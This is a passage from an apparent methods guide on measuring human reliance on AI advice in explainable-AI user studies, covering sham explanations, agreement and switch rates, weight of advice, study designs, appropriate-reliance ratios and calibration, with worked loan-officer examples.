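The method also requires knowing the correct explanation exactly, so Baer and colleagues created artificial data and used no actual AI. A real method's heatmap may already be misplaced by an unknown amount, in which case moving it could make it more accurate. For highlighted words, the equivalent of moving the heatmap is to keep, say, 7 of the 10 important words and replace the other 3 with random unimportant ones.

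### When random explanations beat chance

Participants can do surprisingly well even when the sham explanation they see is completely random. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to choose the more accurate of two models that predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings. Each person made ten choices. For each choice, they saw both models' predictions for the same listing, how far off each prediction was, and a bar chart of the inputs that mattered most to each model, such as the number of bedrooms or the cleaning fee.

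The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both on New York listings, where the New York model did better. Participants were correct if they chose the New York model.

Each participant saw bar charts from only one of four sources. Two were ridge and lasso regression, simple formulas whose weights serve as the explanation. The third was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a more complex model's output. The fourth was the "placebo explanation", which showed random importances drawn from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. All the charts had the same style. Some participants saw models that used "dense" data, with 19 numerical inputs, and others saw models that used "sparse" data, with eight more inputs that were mostly categories such as room type.

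| Share of correct choices | Overall | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Random weights | 54.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 55.1% | 46.7% |

Random weights can't help anyone choose between two models, so the group that saw them should have scored about 50%. It did on dense data, but on sparse data it scored 60.2%, which is very unlikely to be luck. If the groups were about equal in size, each of these scores comes from roughly 1,000 choices and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, or somewhat more because each person made ten choices. The researchers also randomised which model appeared on which side, so a habit of picking the left one wouldn't explain the result.

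Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants used the errors on the screen. With nothing to learn from the chart, a person might choose the model with the smaller error on that listing. This rule gives the right answer for 5 of the 10 dense listings and 6 of the 10 sparse ones. The instructions had warned participants that the model with the smaller error on one listing would not always be better on new ones.

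The match is suspiciously close, because the rule alone accounts for the sparse score of 60.2% only if nearly everyone followed it nearly all the time, despite the warning. If half of the group had followed the rule and the other half had guessed, the score would have been 55%. Dinu and colleagues call their account speculative and say that it needs a proper experiment. They also released their data, which allows a simpler check. If their account is right, most of the random group should have chosen wrongly on the four sparse listings where the worse model had the smaller error.

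Without the random group, the researchers would have compared SHAP's 69.5% on sparse data with the 50% expected by chance and wrongly credited the explanations with the full 19.5-point gain. More than half of that gain also appeared with random weights. SHAP beat random weights by 9.3 points on sparse data and 3.1 on dense data. Real explanations can also do worse than random ones, as ridge regression did by 13.5 points on sparse data.

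The experiment did not test this suspicion directly because it had no group that saw the predictions and errors without any chart. If such a group had also scored 60% on sparse data, the rest of the screen would have accounted for the score and the random charts would have had no effect. A score of 50% would have meant that something in the random charts helped.

Another weakness in the comparison between the real methods is that their charts described different models. On sparse data, the New York and Los Angeles models behind the SHAP charts had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while those behind the ridge charts had 0.61 and 0.46. The wider gap between the SHAP models may have been visible in the errors on the screen, making the choice easier for the SHAP group, which could explain part of SHAP's lead over ridge.

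### Checks before launch

Dinu and colleagues could have found the problem before recruiting anyone by scoring a few simple strategies on their ten listings. Any researcher can do this in an afternoon by calculating how often participants would be right if they always chose the smaller error, the longest bar or the more confident prediction, or always followed the AI. If a strategy beats chance and the study isn't about that strategy, the researcher can swap some cases until it scores 50%, or remove the cue from the screen. With only ten cases, a small imbalance matters because each case moves the score by 10 points.

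A more general check is to show pilot participants the sham without the case or the advice, and ask them to guess the AI's output and, separately, the correct answer. The researcher then tests whether either set of guesses beats chance. The pilot has to be fairly large. With 200 guesses between two options, chance alone can easily produce anything from 43% to 57% correct, so a small leak of information would go unnoticed.

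A trained model can make far more guesses. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed such a procedure to help researchers decide which real explanations deserve a user study. It has three steps:

1. Generate many examples of exactly what a participant would see, each with the correct answer to the question the participant would face.
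2. Train a model to predict the answer from that information.
3. Test it on new examples.

If the model does well, the explanation contains the information needed for the task. In their experiments, large differences between explanations in this simulation corresponded to similar differences among people.

The same procedure can test a sham explanation. The researcher trains one model on the whole screen, including the sham, and another on the same screen without it. If the first does better, the sham is informative. The second model's score shows how well the task can be done from the rest of the screen, a measure the Airbnb study needed. Neither score predicts how well people will do. Chen and colleagues warn that their simulation leaves out human biases, and a model may exploit a faint pattern that no participant would notice in 20 cases. It may also miss a hint that takes knowledge of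 the world to understand.

Some leakage may be unavoidable because the real explanations leak as well. Hase and colleagues control for leakage, though they don't regard it as a flaw in an explanation. They divide the cases into those where the explanation alone reveals the AI's output and those where it doesn't, measure how much the explanation improves predictions in each set, and average the two results with equal weight so that explanations that merely restate the answer can't dominate the score. In a placebo test, a researcher could compare the real and sham groups separately in the two sets of cases. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* instead hid the explanations during the final test, so participants could use only what they had learned from them earlier.

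The sham should also look like the real explanation. Researchers can match some features by measuring them, such as the number of words and highlights, the length of the longest bar, and how long the explanation takes to appear. *Quality Without Usefulness* limited its texts to 200 words and six bullet points. To check other features, researchers can show pilot participants a mixture of real and sham explanations and ask which are fake. Placebic sentences will usually fail this demanding test. But participants in the main study normally see only one kind of explanation, so a fairer test for placebic sentences is to show each pilot participant one kind and ask whether the explanations seemed genuine. If many more people doubt the sham explanations than the real ones, the sham needs rewriting.

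Finally, the researcher should go through the sham sentence by sentence and mark every claim that the no-explanation group never sees. A shuffled text may mention a loan applicant's age when the screen doesn't show it. A bogus text may call a case "clear", which signals confidence, or argue that a song's theme will appeal to a wide audience, which is a reason to expect a good result regardless of its source. *Quality Without Usefulness* never showed its written explanations without the underlying numbers, because the texts repeated those numbers and would have given them to only one group. If a claim like this can't be cut without ruining the explanation, the researcher can show the same fact to every group.

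## Measuring agreement and switching

After choosing the groups and building the sham, the researcher decides how to measure reliance. The loan officer example used the agreement rate. Another measure, the switch rate, covers only cases where the user initially disagrees with the AI.

agreement rate = cases in which the final answer matches the AI's / all cases

switch rate = cases in which the user changes to the AI's answer / cases in which the first answer differs from the AI's

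Suppose an officer judges 20 applications, at first disagrees with the AI about 8 of them, and switches to the AI's answer on 2 of those 8. The switch rate is 2/8, or 25%. The agreement rate is 14/20, or 70%, because the officer already agreed with the AI about the other 12 and now agrees about 2 more.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) defines both measures this way and calls them the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. In its first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person answered, saw a model's prediction and could then revise the answer. Some participants were told that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others were given no accuracy figure. This information accounted for 3.6% of the variation in agreement and 6.1% of the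 variation in switching. Halfway through, everyone learned how accurate the model had been so far. After that, no two groups differed significantly in agreement, but five pairs of groups still differed in switching.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) calls switching a stricter measure than agreement because it counts only deliberate moves to the AI's answer. Participants predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. One group saw the AI's confidence along with its prediction, another saw an explanation, and a third saw neither. The groups differed significantly in switching (p = .028) but not in agreement (p = .537), even though both measures came from the same answers. The comparison included only 27 people, so it is more useful for showing how the measures differ than as evidence about explanations.

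The reason for the difference is simple arithmetic. Let m be the share of cases in which the first answer already matches the AI's. If people keep those answers, then

agreement rate = m + (1 − m) × switch rate

When m, the share of initial answers that match the AI's, is 60%, a 10-point rise in the switch rate raises the agreement rate by only 4 points, and by only 1 point when m is 90%. This calculation assumes that people keep answers the AI agrees with, which is usually a safe assumption. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that people abandoned an answer the AI agreed with in only 0.68% of cases.

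Readers should check how a paper defines switching. Zhang and colleagues also had groups who decided whether to hand a case over to the AI without ever seeing its prediction. For these groups, the "switch percentage" was the share of all cases they handed over, which is not comparable with a share of disagreements.

### Weight of advice

Some tasks ask for a number, such as how much to lend, and the user's final answer will rarely match the AI's exactly. Weight of advice measures how far the user moves towards the AI's number:

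weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If an officer would lend $10,000, the AI advises $20,000 and the officer settles on $14,000, the weight of advice is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means that the officer adopted it fully. (The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, by Raees and Papangelis (2026), prints this fraction upside down. That version would give the officer a weight of 2.5, and would divide by zero for anyone who ignored the advice.)

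The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. The vertical bars also remove the direction of the change. An officer who reacts to the advice by dropping from $10,000 to $8,000 gets a weight of 0.2, the same as one who goes up to $12,000. Without the bars, the first officer would get −0.2. Researchers should decide how to handle these cases before they see the data.

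Averages can also hide differences between participants. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave almost equal weight to their own first estimates and the AI's, with an average weight of advice close to 0.5. In general, an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moves halfway to the AI's estimate, or that half of the people adopt its estimate and the other half ignore it. A chart of the individual weights would distinguish these cases.

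According to the literature reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their own judgment, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed. Researchers running a placebo test should therefore check that the groups' first answers were similar.

### One step or two

In a one-step procedure, users see the case, the AI's advice and any explanation together, and answer once. In a two-step procedure, they first answer on their own, then see the advice and explanation and can revise their answer. The two-step procedure comes from the judge-advisor system, a classic design for studying how people take advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) and many other AI studies have adopted this design.

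Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used a two-step design, in which participants answer before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Four used a one-step design, in which participants answer only after seeing the advice, and some studies used both. The preference for two-step designs is probably weaker in the wider literature, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and several of the measures they looked for require an answer given before the advice.

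Agreement with the AI in a one-step study can reflect either influence or coincidence. As Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, a user's answer may match the AI's because the advice changed the user's mind or because they would have given that answer anyway. Coincidental agreement is common when there are only two possible answers. If the AI is right in 75% of cases, a user working alone is right in 65%, and their errors are unrelated, the two will agree in 57.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35) even if the user never sees the advice.

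A placebo test can still use agreement as a measure, even though some matches between a participant's answer and the AI's are coincidental. If the researcher assigns people to groups at random, the real and sham groups should have about the same number of these matches. Any difference in agreement beyond chance then comes from the explanations, though it will be smaller than the difference in switching and harder to detect.

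A one-step study can also estimate how often people switched if it includes a group without AI. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

switch rate = (agreement rate − m) / (1 − m)

where m is now how often people working alone happen to match the AI. If they match it in 60% of cases and people with advice match it in 78%, the implied switch rate is 18/40, or 45%. Tejeda and colleagues built a more refined version of this. Their participants sorted noisy images into 16 categories, with the AI's help in some blocks and without it in others. From the unaided answers, a statistical model estimated each person's skill and each image's difficulty. It then worked out what the person would probably have answered without help, and how often the advice had changed that answer. The pattern of reliance it inferred was similar to the one that Tejeda and colleagues observed directly in a separate two-step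 experiment.

A two-step study needs no such model, but asking for a first answer may change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. People may defend an answer they have committed to, or be reluctant to reopen a case they have finished. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output at once, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first. The two-step group later revised only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those that had disagreed with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, the one-step group marked it as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the two-step group (p = .07).

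Overall agreement was 91% in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group, a small but significant difference. These high figures are a poor measure of the AI's influence because the AI flagged only 11% of the possible findings. Someone who always answered "absent", ignoring both the X-rays and the AI, would also have agreed with it 89% of the time.

Other comparisons mostly point the same way, but the effect isn't constant:

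- Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that people followed advice less when it appeared only after they had given an answer that contradicted it. This can reduce over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong, but it also increases under-reliance, which means rejecting the AI when it is right. Overall performance did not change significantly. In an ordinary two-step study the AI also confirms many answers, so people may react to it differently.
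- *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found similar over-reliance in both procedures when people had plenty of time. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first over-relied more.
- An earlier study by Fogliato and colleagues, with laypeople instead of experts, detected no difference between the procedures.
- In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after. This experiment varied the order of the information and not whether people answered first, so it is only indirect evidence.

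A two-step procedure may also change how much attention people pay to explanations. In a two-step study by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent about 46% less time on the final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer. In one such case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction, and 87% of the participants who saw it failed to follow it. Most of the content effect in a two-step study therefore probably comes from disagreements. The presence effect may shrink too. If a sham explanation works by making people feel that they needn't think for themselves, it has less chance to do so once they have thought about the case.

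To find out whether an explanation changes people's minds, it is usually better to use two steps, in which participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses the first answers to calculate a benchmark for how well people would do if they combined their judgment with the AI's in the best possible way. If the study is meant to guide a product that shows its advice immediately, the researcher should use one step, in which participants see the advice before they answer, and include a group without AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) uses one step because many real systems work this way, especially those in which people check labels proposed by an AI.

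### When the random explanation looks best

Neither agreement nor switching measures whether the AI was right. To see why this can matter, suppose three groups of loan officers each judge 100 applications in two steps, and every application has one correct answer, approve or refuse. In each group, the officers' first answers match the AI's in 60 cases, and the AI is right in 46 of those. In the 40 cases where they disagree, the AI is right in 24 and the officer in 16.

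| | No explanation | Random explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer matches the AI's | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Switches when the AI is right (of 24) | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (of 16) | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| All switches (of 40) | 18 | 24 | 22 |
| **Agreement rate** | 78% | 84% | 82% |
| **Switch rate** | 45% | 60% | 55% |

The random explanation scores highest on both measures. It raises agreement by 6 points over no explanation, while the real one raises it by 4, so the effect of presence is 6 points and the effect of content is −2. For switching, presence adds 15 points and content takes away 5. A researcher who regards more reliance as better would conclude that the content of the explanations did harm.

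The rows for right and wrong advice show the opposite. Random explanations made officers more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, adding three switches to right answers and three to wrong ones. Real explanations added five switches to right answers and removed one to a wrong answer, so officers who saw them made the most correct decisions. The content effect on agreement is negative because real explanations helped officers resist bad advice, as good explanations should.

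Counting agreement and switching separately for right and wrong advice would still miss some changes in how people use an AI. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), one group received help judging how confident to be in their own answers. Their agreement and switch rates did not differ significantly from those of a group without this help. But when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident.

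### Other ways the measures mislead

The switch rate can depend on very few cases. With 40 disagreements and a rate near 50%, its standard error is about 8 points, so even the 15-point gap between the random group and the group without explanations could easily be due to chance. With 10 disagreements, the standard error is 16 points. Using more cases helps, but disagreements stay scarce if the same cases are easy for both the AI and the users. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why showing the AI's confidence did not improve accuracy in their study. Seeing high confidence made people follow the AI more, but they had seldom disagreed with it in those cases.

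The method of averaging also matters when there are few disagreements. Suppose one officer disagrees with the AI once and switches, while another disagrees 20 times and switches 4 times. The average of their individual switch rates (100% and 20%) is 60%, but together they switched in 5 of 21 disagreements, or 24%. An officer who never disagrees has no switch rate and drops out of the first calculation. Researchers should report which method they used and how many disagreements each group had.

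If the AI is much better than the users, almost anything that makes them follow it will improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%. If the AI's errors were unrelated to people's errors, the AI was right in roughly 86% of their disagreements, so a participant who knew nothing about the reviews would have done better by switching every time. In such a task, a sham that only makes the AI look impressive will raise agreement, switching and accuracy together. When Zhang and colleagues separated Lai and Tan's results into right and wrong predictions, they found that the explanations and other aids had made people more willing to accept both. For their own study, they chose a task that avoided this problem because the AI (75%) was only somewhat better than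 the participants (65%).

The opposite problem arises when people hardly ever switch. If officers change their minds in 5% of disagreements without an explanation, a sham explanation can lower the rate by at most 5 points. If the rate is also 5% with real explanations, the explanations may be useless, or the officers may have made up their minds before seeing them. The veterinary radiologists switched at about this rate, and switch rates were also low in the Eurovision study. A small pilot without explanations can reveal the problem in advance. The researcher can then choose harder cases, where people are less sure of their first answers, or use a one-step design.

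Both measures also assume that the AI gives an answer that the user's answer can match. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. A loan officer who asks a chatbot about an application may get three paragraphs of considerations, then accept one consideration and reject another. To calculate a switch rate, the researcher would have to make the chatbot end with a clear recommendation, or break its text into claims and record which ones the officer accepted.

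## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

When the AI makes a clear recommendation and the researcher knows the right answer, the study can measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios for this, which many later studies use. Both ratios require a two-step procedure.

relative AI reliance = cases where the user began wrong, the AI was right and the user ended right / all cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right

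relative self-reliance = cases where the user began right, the AI was wrong and the user stayed right / all cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance is how often users with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one, and relative self-reliance is how often users with a correct answer keep it when the AI contradicts it. A perfect user would score 100% on both. If there are only two possible answers, the shortfall from 100% in relative AI reliance is the rate of under-reliance, and the shortfall in relative self-reliance is the rate of over-reliance.

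The three groups of loan officers from the last example score as follows:

| | No explanation | Random explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Relative self-reliance | 62.5% | 43.8% | 68.8% |
| Final accuracy | 68% | 68% | 74% |

The random explanation raised agreement with the AI but left accuracy unchanged, because extra switches to wrong answers offset the extra switches to right ones. The content effect was negative for agreement, but it is positive for relative AI reliance (8 points), relative self-reliance (25 points) and accuracy (6 points).

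Reporting only one of the ratios can hide a trade-off like the one the random explanation produced. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise, with the drop in self-reliance somewhere between 1% and 25%.

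### Which cases count

Papers use "over-reliance" to mean different fractions. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, count only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Raees and Papangelis describe a broader "traditional" view, which counts every case where both the AI's answer and the user's final answer were wrong, even if the user had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

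The choice of definition makes a large difference. In the loan example, the AI is wrong about 30 applications, and the officers initially make the same mistake on 14 of them. Without an explanation, they switch to the AI's wrong answer on 6 of the other 16. Their over-reliance is therefore 37.5% (6/16) under the narrow definition and 67% (20/30) under the broad one.

Schemmer and colleagues prefer the narrow definition because the AI does not cause mistakes that users would have made anyway. The broad definition is practical because it works in one-step studies. It can still show a difference between randomly assigned groups, though counting those mistakes makes the difference smaller. Random explanations raise over-reliance by 19 points under the narrow definition and by 10 under the broad one.

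Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten took the traditional view and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that labels all eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer, so it also covers cases where the AI confirms a user's mistake. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis think researchers neglect. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, used in 16 studies.

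### Following more or choosing better

Suppose an officer switches in a random 30% of disagreements. The officer's relative AI reliance will be about 30% and relative self-reliance about 70%. If someone can't tell good advice from bad, the two ratios will add up to about 100% at any switch rate. Only a sum above 100% indicates that people were distinguishing good advice from bad. The sums for the loan officers are 112.5% without an explanation, 106% with a random one and 140% with a real one.

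This check changes how to interpret the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the ratios. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half also saw highlighted words as an explanation.

| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Sum | 101.5% | 108.3% |

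Participants who saw no highlights switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answers regardless of the quality of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% of cases in which these participants rejected wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it, but the same participants rejected correct advice almost as often (70.4%).

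The highlights raised relative AI reliance by 9.3 points (p = .05). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people weren't simply following the AI more often, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence, since the standard error of that change was about 4 points and the true fall could have been 10 points. The sum of the two ratios rose by 6.9 points, with a standard error of roughly 6 if the two changes are independent. The study also had no sham group, so random highlights might have produced the same result.

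A better approach is to test directly whether explanations' effect on how often people follow the AI depends on whether the AI is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which ran this test, explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. However, their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = .387), so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

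Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, gives each of these tendencies its own number. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people distinguish good advice from bad:

d′ = z(share followed when the AI is right) − z(share followed when the AI is wrong)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence people need before they follow the AI. For the loan officers, d′ is 0.32 without an explanation, 0.16 with a random one and 1.04 with a real one. The random explanation made the officers more willing to follow the AI and slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for this method because the design of an AI system can shift people's criterion without visibly changing accuracy or agreement.

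Real users often tell good AI advice from bad about as poorly as the invented officers without explanations, and they are more stubborn. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%. These figures give a d′ of about 0.43. The 80% reflects little skill, because people usually kept their answers whether the AI was right or wrong. They ended up right in about 52% of disagreements and would have been right in about 62% if they had always followed the AI.

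Berger and colleagues compared this with letting a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice, settle each disagreement. They simulated the procedure with answers people had given unaided. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48. On these pooled figures, the second person was hardly better at telling who was right but was much more willing to side with the AI. Berger and colleagues conclude from their own model that users of AI advice rely on it too little and are too poor at telling good advice from bad.

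### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Neither d′ nor the two ratios measure how many correct decisions people lose through each failing. A researcher can estimate this by comparing a group's accuracy with what it would have been if the group had followed the AI equally often but chosen different occasions to do so.

Without an explanation, the loan officers followed the AI in 45% of their 40 disagreements. If they had followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have taken its side in 45% of the 24 cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 55% of the 16 where the officers were right. That gives 10.8 + 8.8 = 19.6 correct decisions. Adding the 46 cases where officer and AI were both right brings the total to 65.6. The officers actually got 68 right, so their choice of when to follow the AI added 2.4 points.

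| | No explanation | Random explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if they chose blindly | 65.6% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| Actual accuracy | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| Gain from choosing | 2.4 points | 1.2 points | 7.6 points |
| Accuracy if they chose perfectly | 80% | 86% | 84% |

All these figures assume that each group follows the AI exactly as often as it did in the example. With the random explanation, the officers follow the AI more often, which helps a little because the AI is right in most disagreements. But they are worse at choosing when to follow it, and this cancels the benefit.

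*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, measures down from the best possible result instead of up from blind choice. It starts with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's, and always picks the answer more likely to pay off. The framework divides the distance between this ideal and a group's actual performance into two losses:

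- Reliance loss is what even a perfect chooser would lose by having to follow the AI as often as the group did.
- Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

An ideal officer who knew who was right in every disagreement would be 86% accurate. The random-explanation group has no reliance loss, because its officers followed the AI in 60% of disagreements and the AI was right in exactly 60%. A researcher who only checked whether people relied on the AI at the ideal rate would therefore give the random explanation a perfect score, even though the group's discrimination loss is 18 points (86 − 68). Without an explanation, the reliance loss is 6 points and the discrimination loss is 12. Real explanations reduce these to 2 and 10.

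The framework expresses each loss as a share of the most that a person and an AI could gain by working together. This gain is measured from the better of the two alone, here the AI at 70%, so the possible gain is 16 points. The random group's discrimination loss is therefore 18/16, or 113%. A loss above 100% means that the officers would have done better by always following the AI. Only the officers with real explanations outperformed the AI. Schemmer and colleagues reserve "appropriate reliance" for this case, in which a person with AI advice outperforms both the person and the AI alone.

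In practice nobody can foresee who will be right every time. Guo and colleagues treat perfect foresight as an upper limit on the ideal, and obtain a lower one by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. The difference matters, because the ideal rate of reliance depends on how much the decision-maker can know. An officer with no way of telling who is right should follow the AI in every disagreement, not in 60% of them. (This would give an accuracy of 70%, compared with 66.8% for blindly following it 60% of the time.)

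The ideal is the same whether or not users get an explanation. Guo and colleagues reason that a perfectly rational person could already infer everything in an explanation from the case and the AI's advice. In a placebo test, researchers can therefore measure the no-explanation, sham and real groups against the same ideal.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of deceptive reviews, the AI alone outperformed every group that received its advice, including the groups shown random heatmaps and those shown real ones. Even the ideal decision-maker barely outperformed the AI. People who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw real heatmaps, but less discrimination loss.

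In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve their performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI slightly too often, but that this barely hurt their performance. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading people to trust it less would have barely helped.

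The third was Fogliato and colleagues' study with laypeople, which had found no difference between one-step and two-step procedures. By the new measures, people who answered before seeing the advice had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have helped them use the advice at a more appropriate rate, but not to choose better when to use it.

The framework applies only when the final decision is a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't cover numerical estimates that fall between them. It also can't separate two possible causes of discrimination loss. People may misjudge when the AI is likely to be right, or when they themselves are likely to be right.

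### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers often describe good reliance as "calibrated", but they use the word for at least three things.

The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) discusses two meanings of calibrated trust. The first is reliance that tracks the AI's correctness from case to case, which this section has measured so far. The second is trust that matches how good the AI is overall. To measure the second, a researcher can ask officers what share of the AI's recommendations they think are right. If they say 85% and the true figure is 70%, they overtrust the AI by 15 percentage points. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't allow this comparison, because it doesn't correspond to a particular level of accuracy.

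People can be well calibrated in one of these senses and not the other. An officer may know that the AI is right 70% of the time but be unable to tell which of its answers are right. Telling users the AI's accuracy can therefore correct their general level of trust without helping them spot individual errors.

The third meaning concerns users' confidence in their own decisions. Someone is calibrated in this sense if, of all the decisions they make with 80% confidence, 80% turn out to be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups decisions by stated confidence and averages the mismatch:

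calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average confidence_b|

Here N is the number of decisions, b indexes the confidence groups, and n_b is the number of decisions in group b.

Suppose an officer makes 10 decisions with 90% confidence, of which 7 are right, and 10 with 60% confidence, of which 8 are right. Confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. Comparing only the averages would hide this error, because average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%.

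A placebo test should report both the calibration error and the simple difference between average confidence and accuracy. If a sham explanation made this officer 5 points more confident about everything, the calibration error would still be 0.20, because the error would rise in one group and fall by the same amount in the other. The difference between average confidence and accuracy would rise from 0 to 5 points, revealing the false reassurance. The calibration error is also unreliable in small samples. With only ten decisions at each of these confidence levels, even a perfectly calibrated officer would have an average error of almost 0.10 by chance.

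Calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative. An officer who is 75% confident about every decision, and right about 75% of them, has a calibration error of zero, but this confidence doesn't show which decisions to double-check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes the related point that people may make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its displayed confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

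### Problems with the two ratios

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance each use only some of the disagreements, so chance affects them even more than it affects the switch rate. In the loan example, relative self-reliance depends on 16 cases per group, and the random explanation's 19-point drop has a standard error of about 17 points. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the AI wrongly contradicted a correct person in about 13% of cases. Someone who judges 20 cases would typically see this two or three times, and some participants would never see it. The best participants also contribute few cases to relative AI reliance, because their initial answers are seldom wrong.

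Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by choosing reviews so that the AI, which was 86% accurate on the full test, was right about exactly half of the 16 each person saw. Still, each of a participant's ratios depended on only about four cases. People who noticed how often the AI was wrong may also have relied on it less than they would in ordinary use. A study that oversamples errors can compare groups, but its final accuracy is weak evidence of how a product would perform.

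Both ratios also depend on the user's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that people's commitment to their first answers contributed to the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. Neither ratio includes cases where the user and the AI agree at first, since, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, researchers can't infer reliance from them. But a good explanation could be especially valuable in these cases. The loan officers and the AI begin with the same wrong answer on 14 applications. If an explanation exposed the AI's faulty reasoning and led officers to correct five of these, accuracy would rise by 5 points, but neither ratio would change.

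High scores don't necessarily mean good decisions, either. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld (2023), gives the example of two people who classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when the AI is right, and they classify the other images themselves. Their reliance is equally good, but one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so their final accuracies are 82% and 55%. Researchers should therefore report the ratios together with final accuracy and the number of cases behind each ratio.

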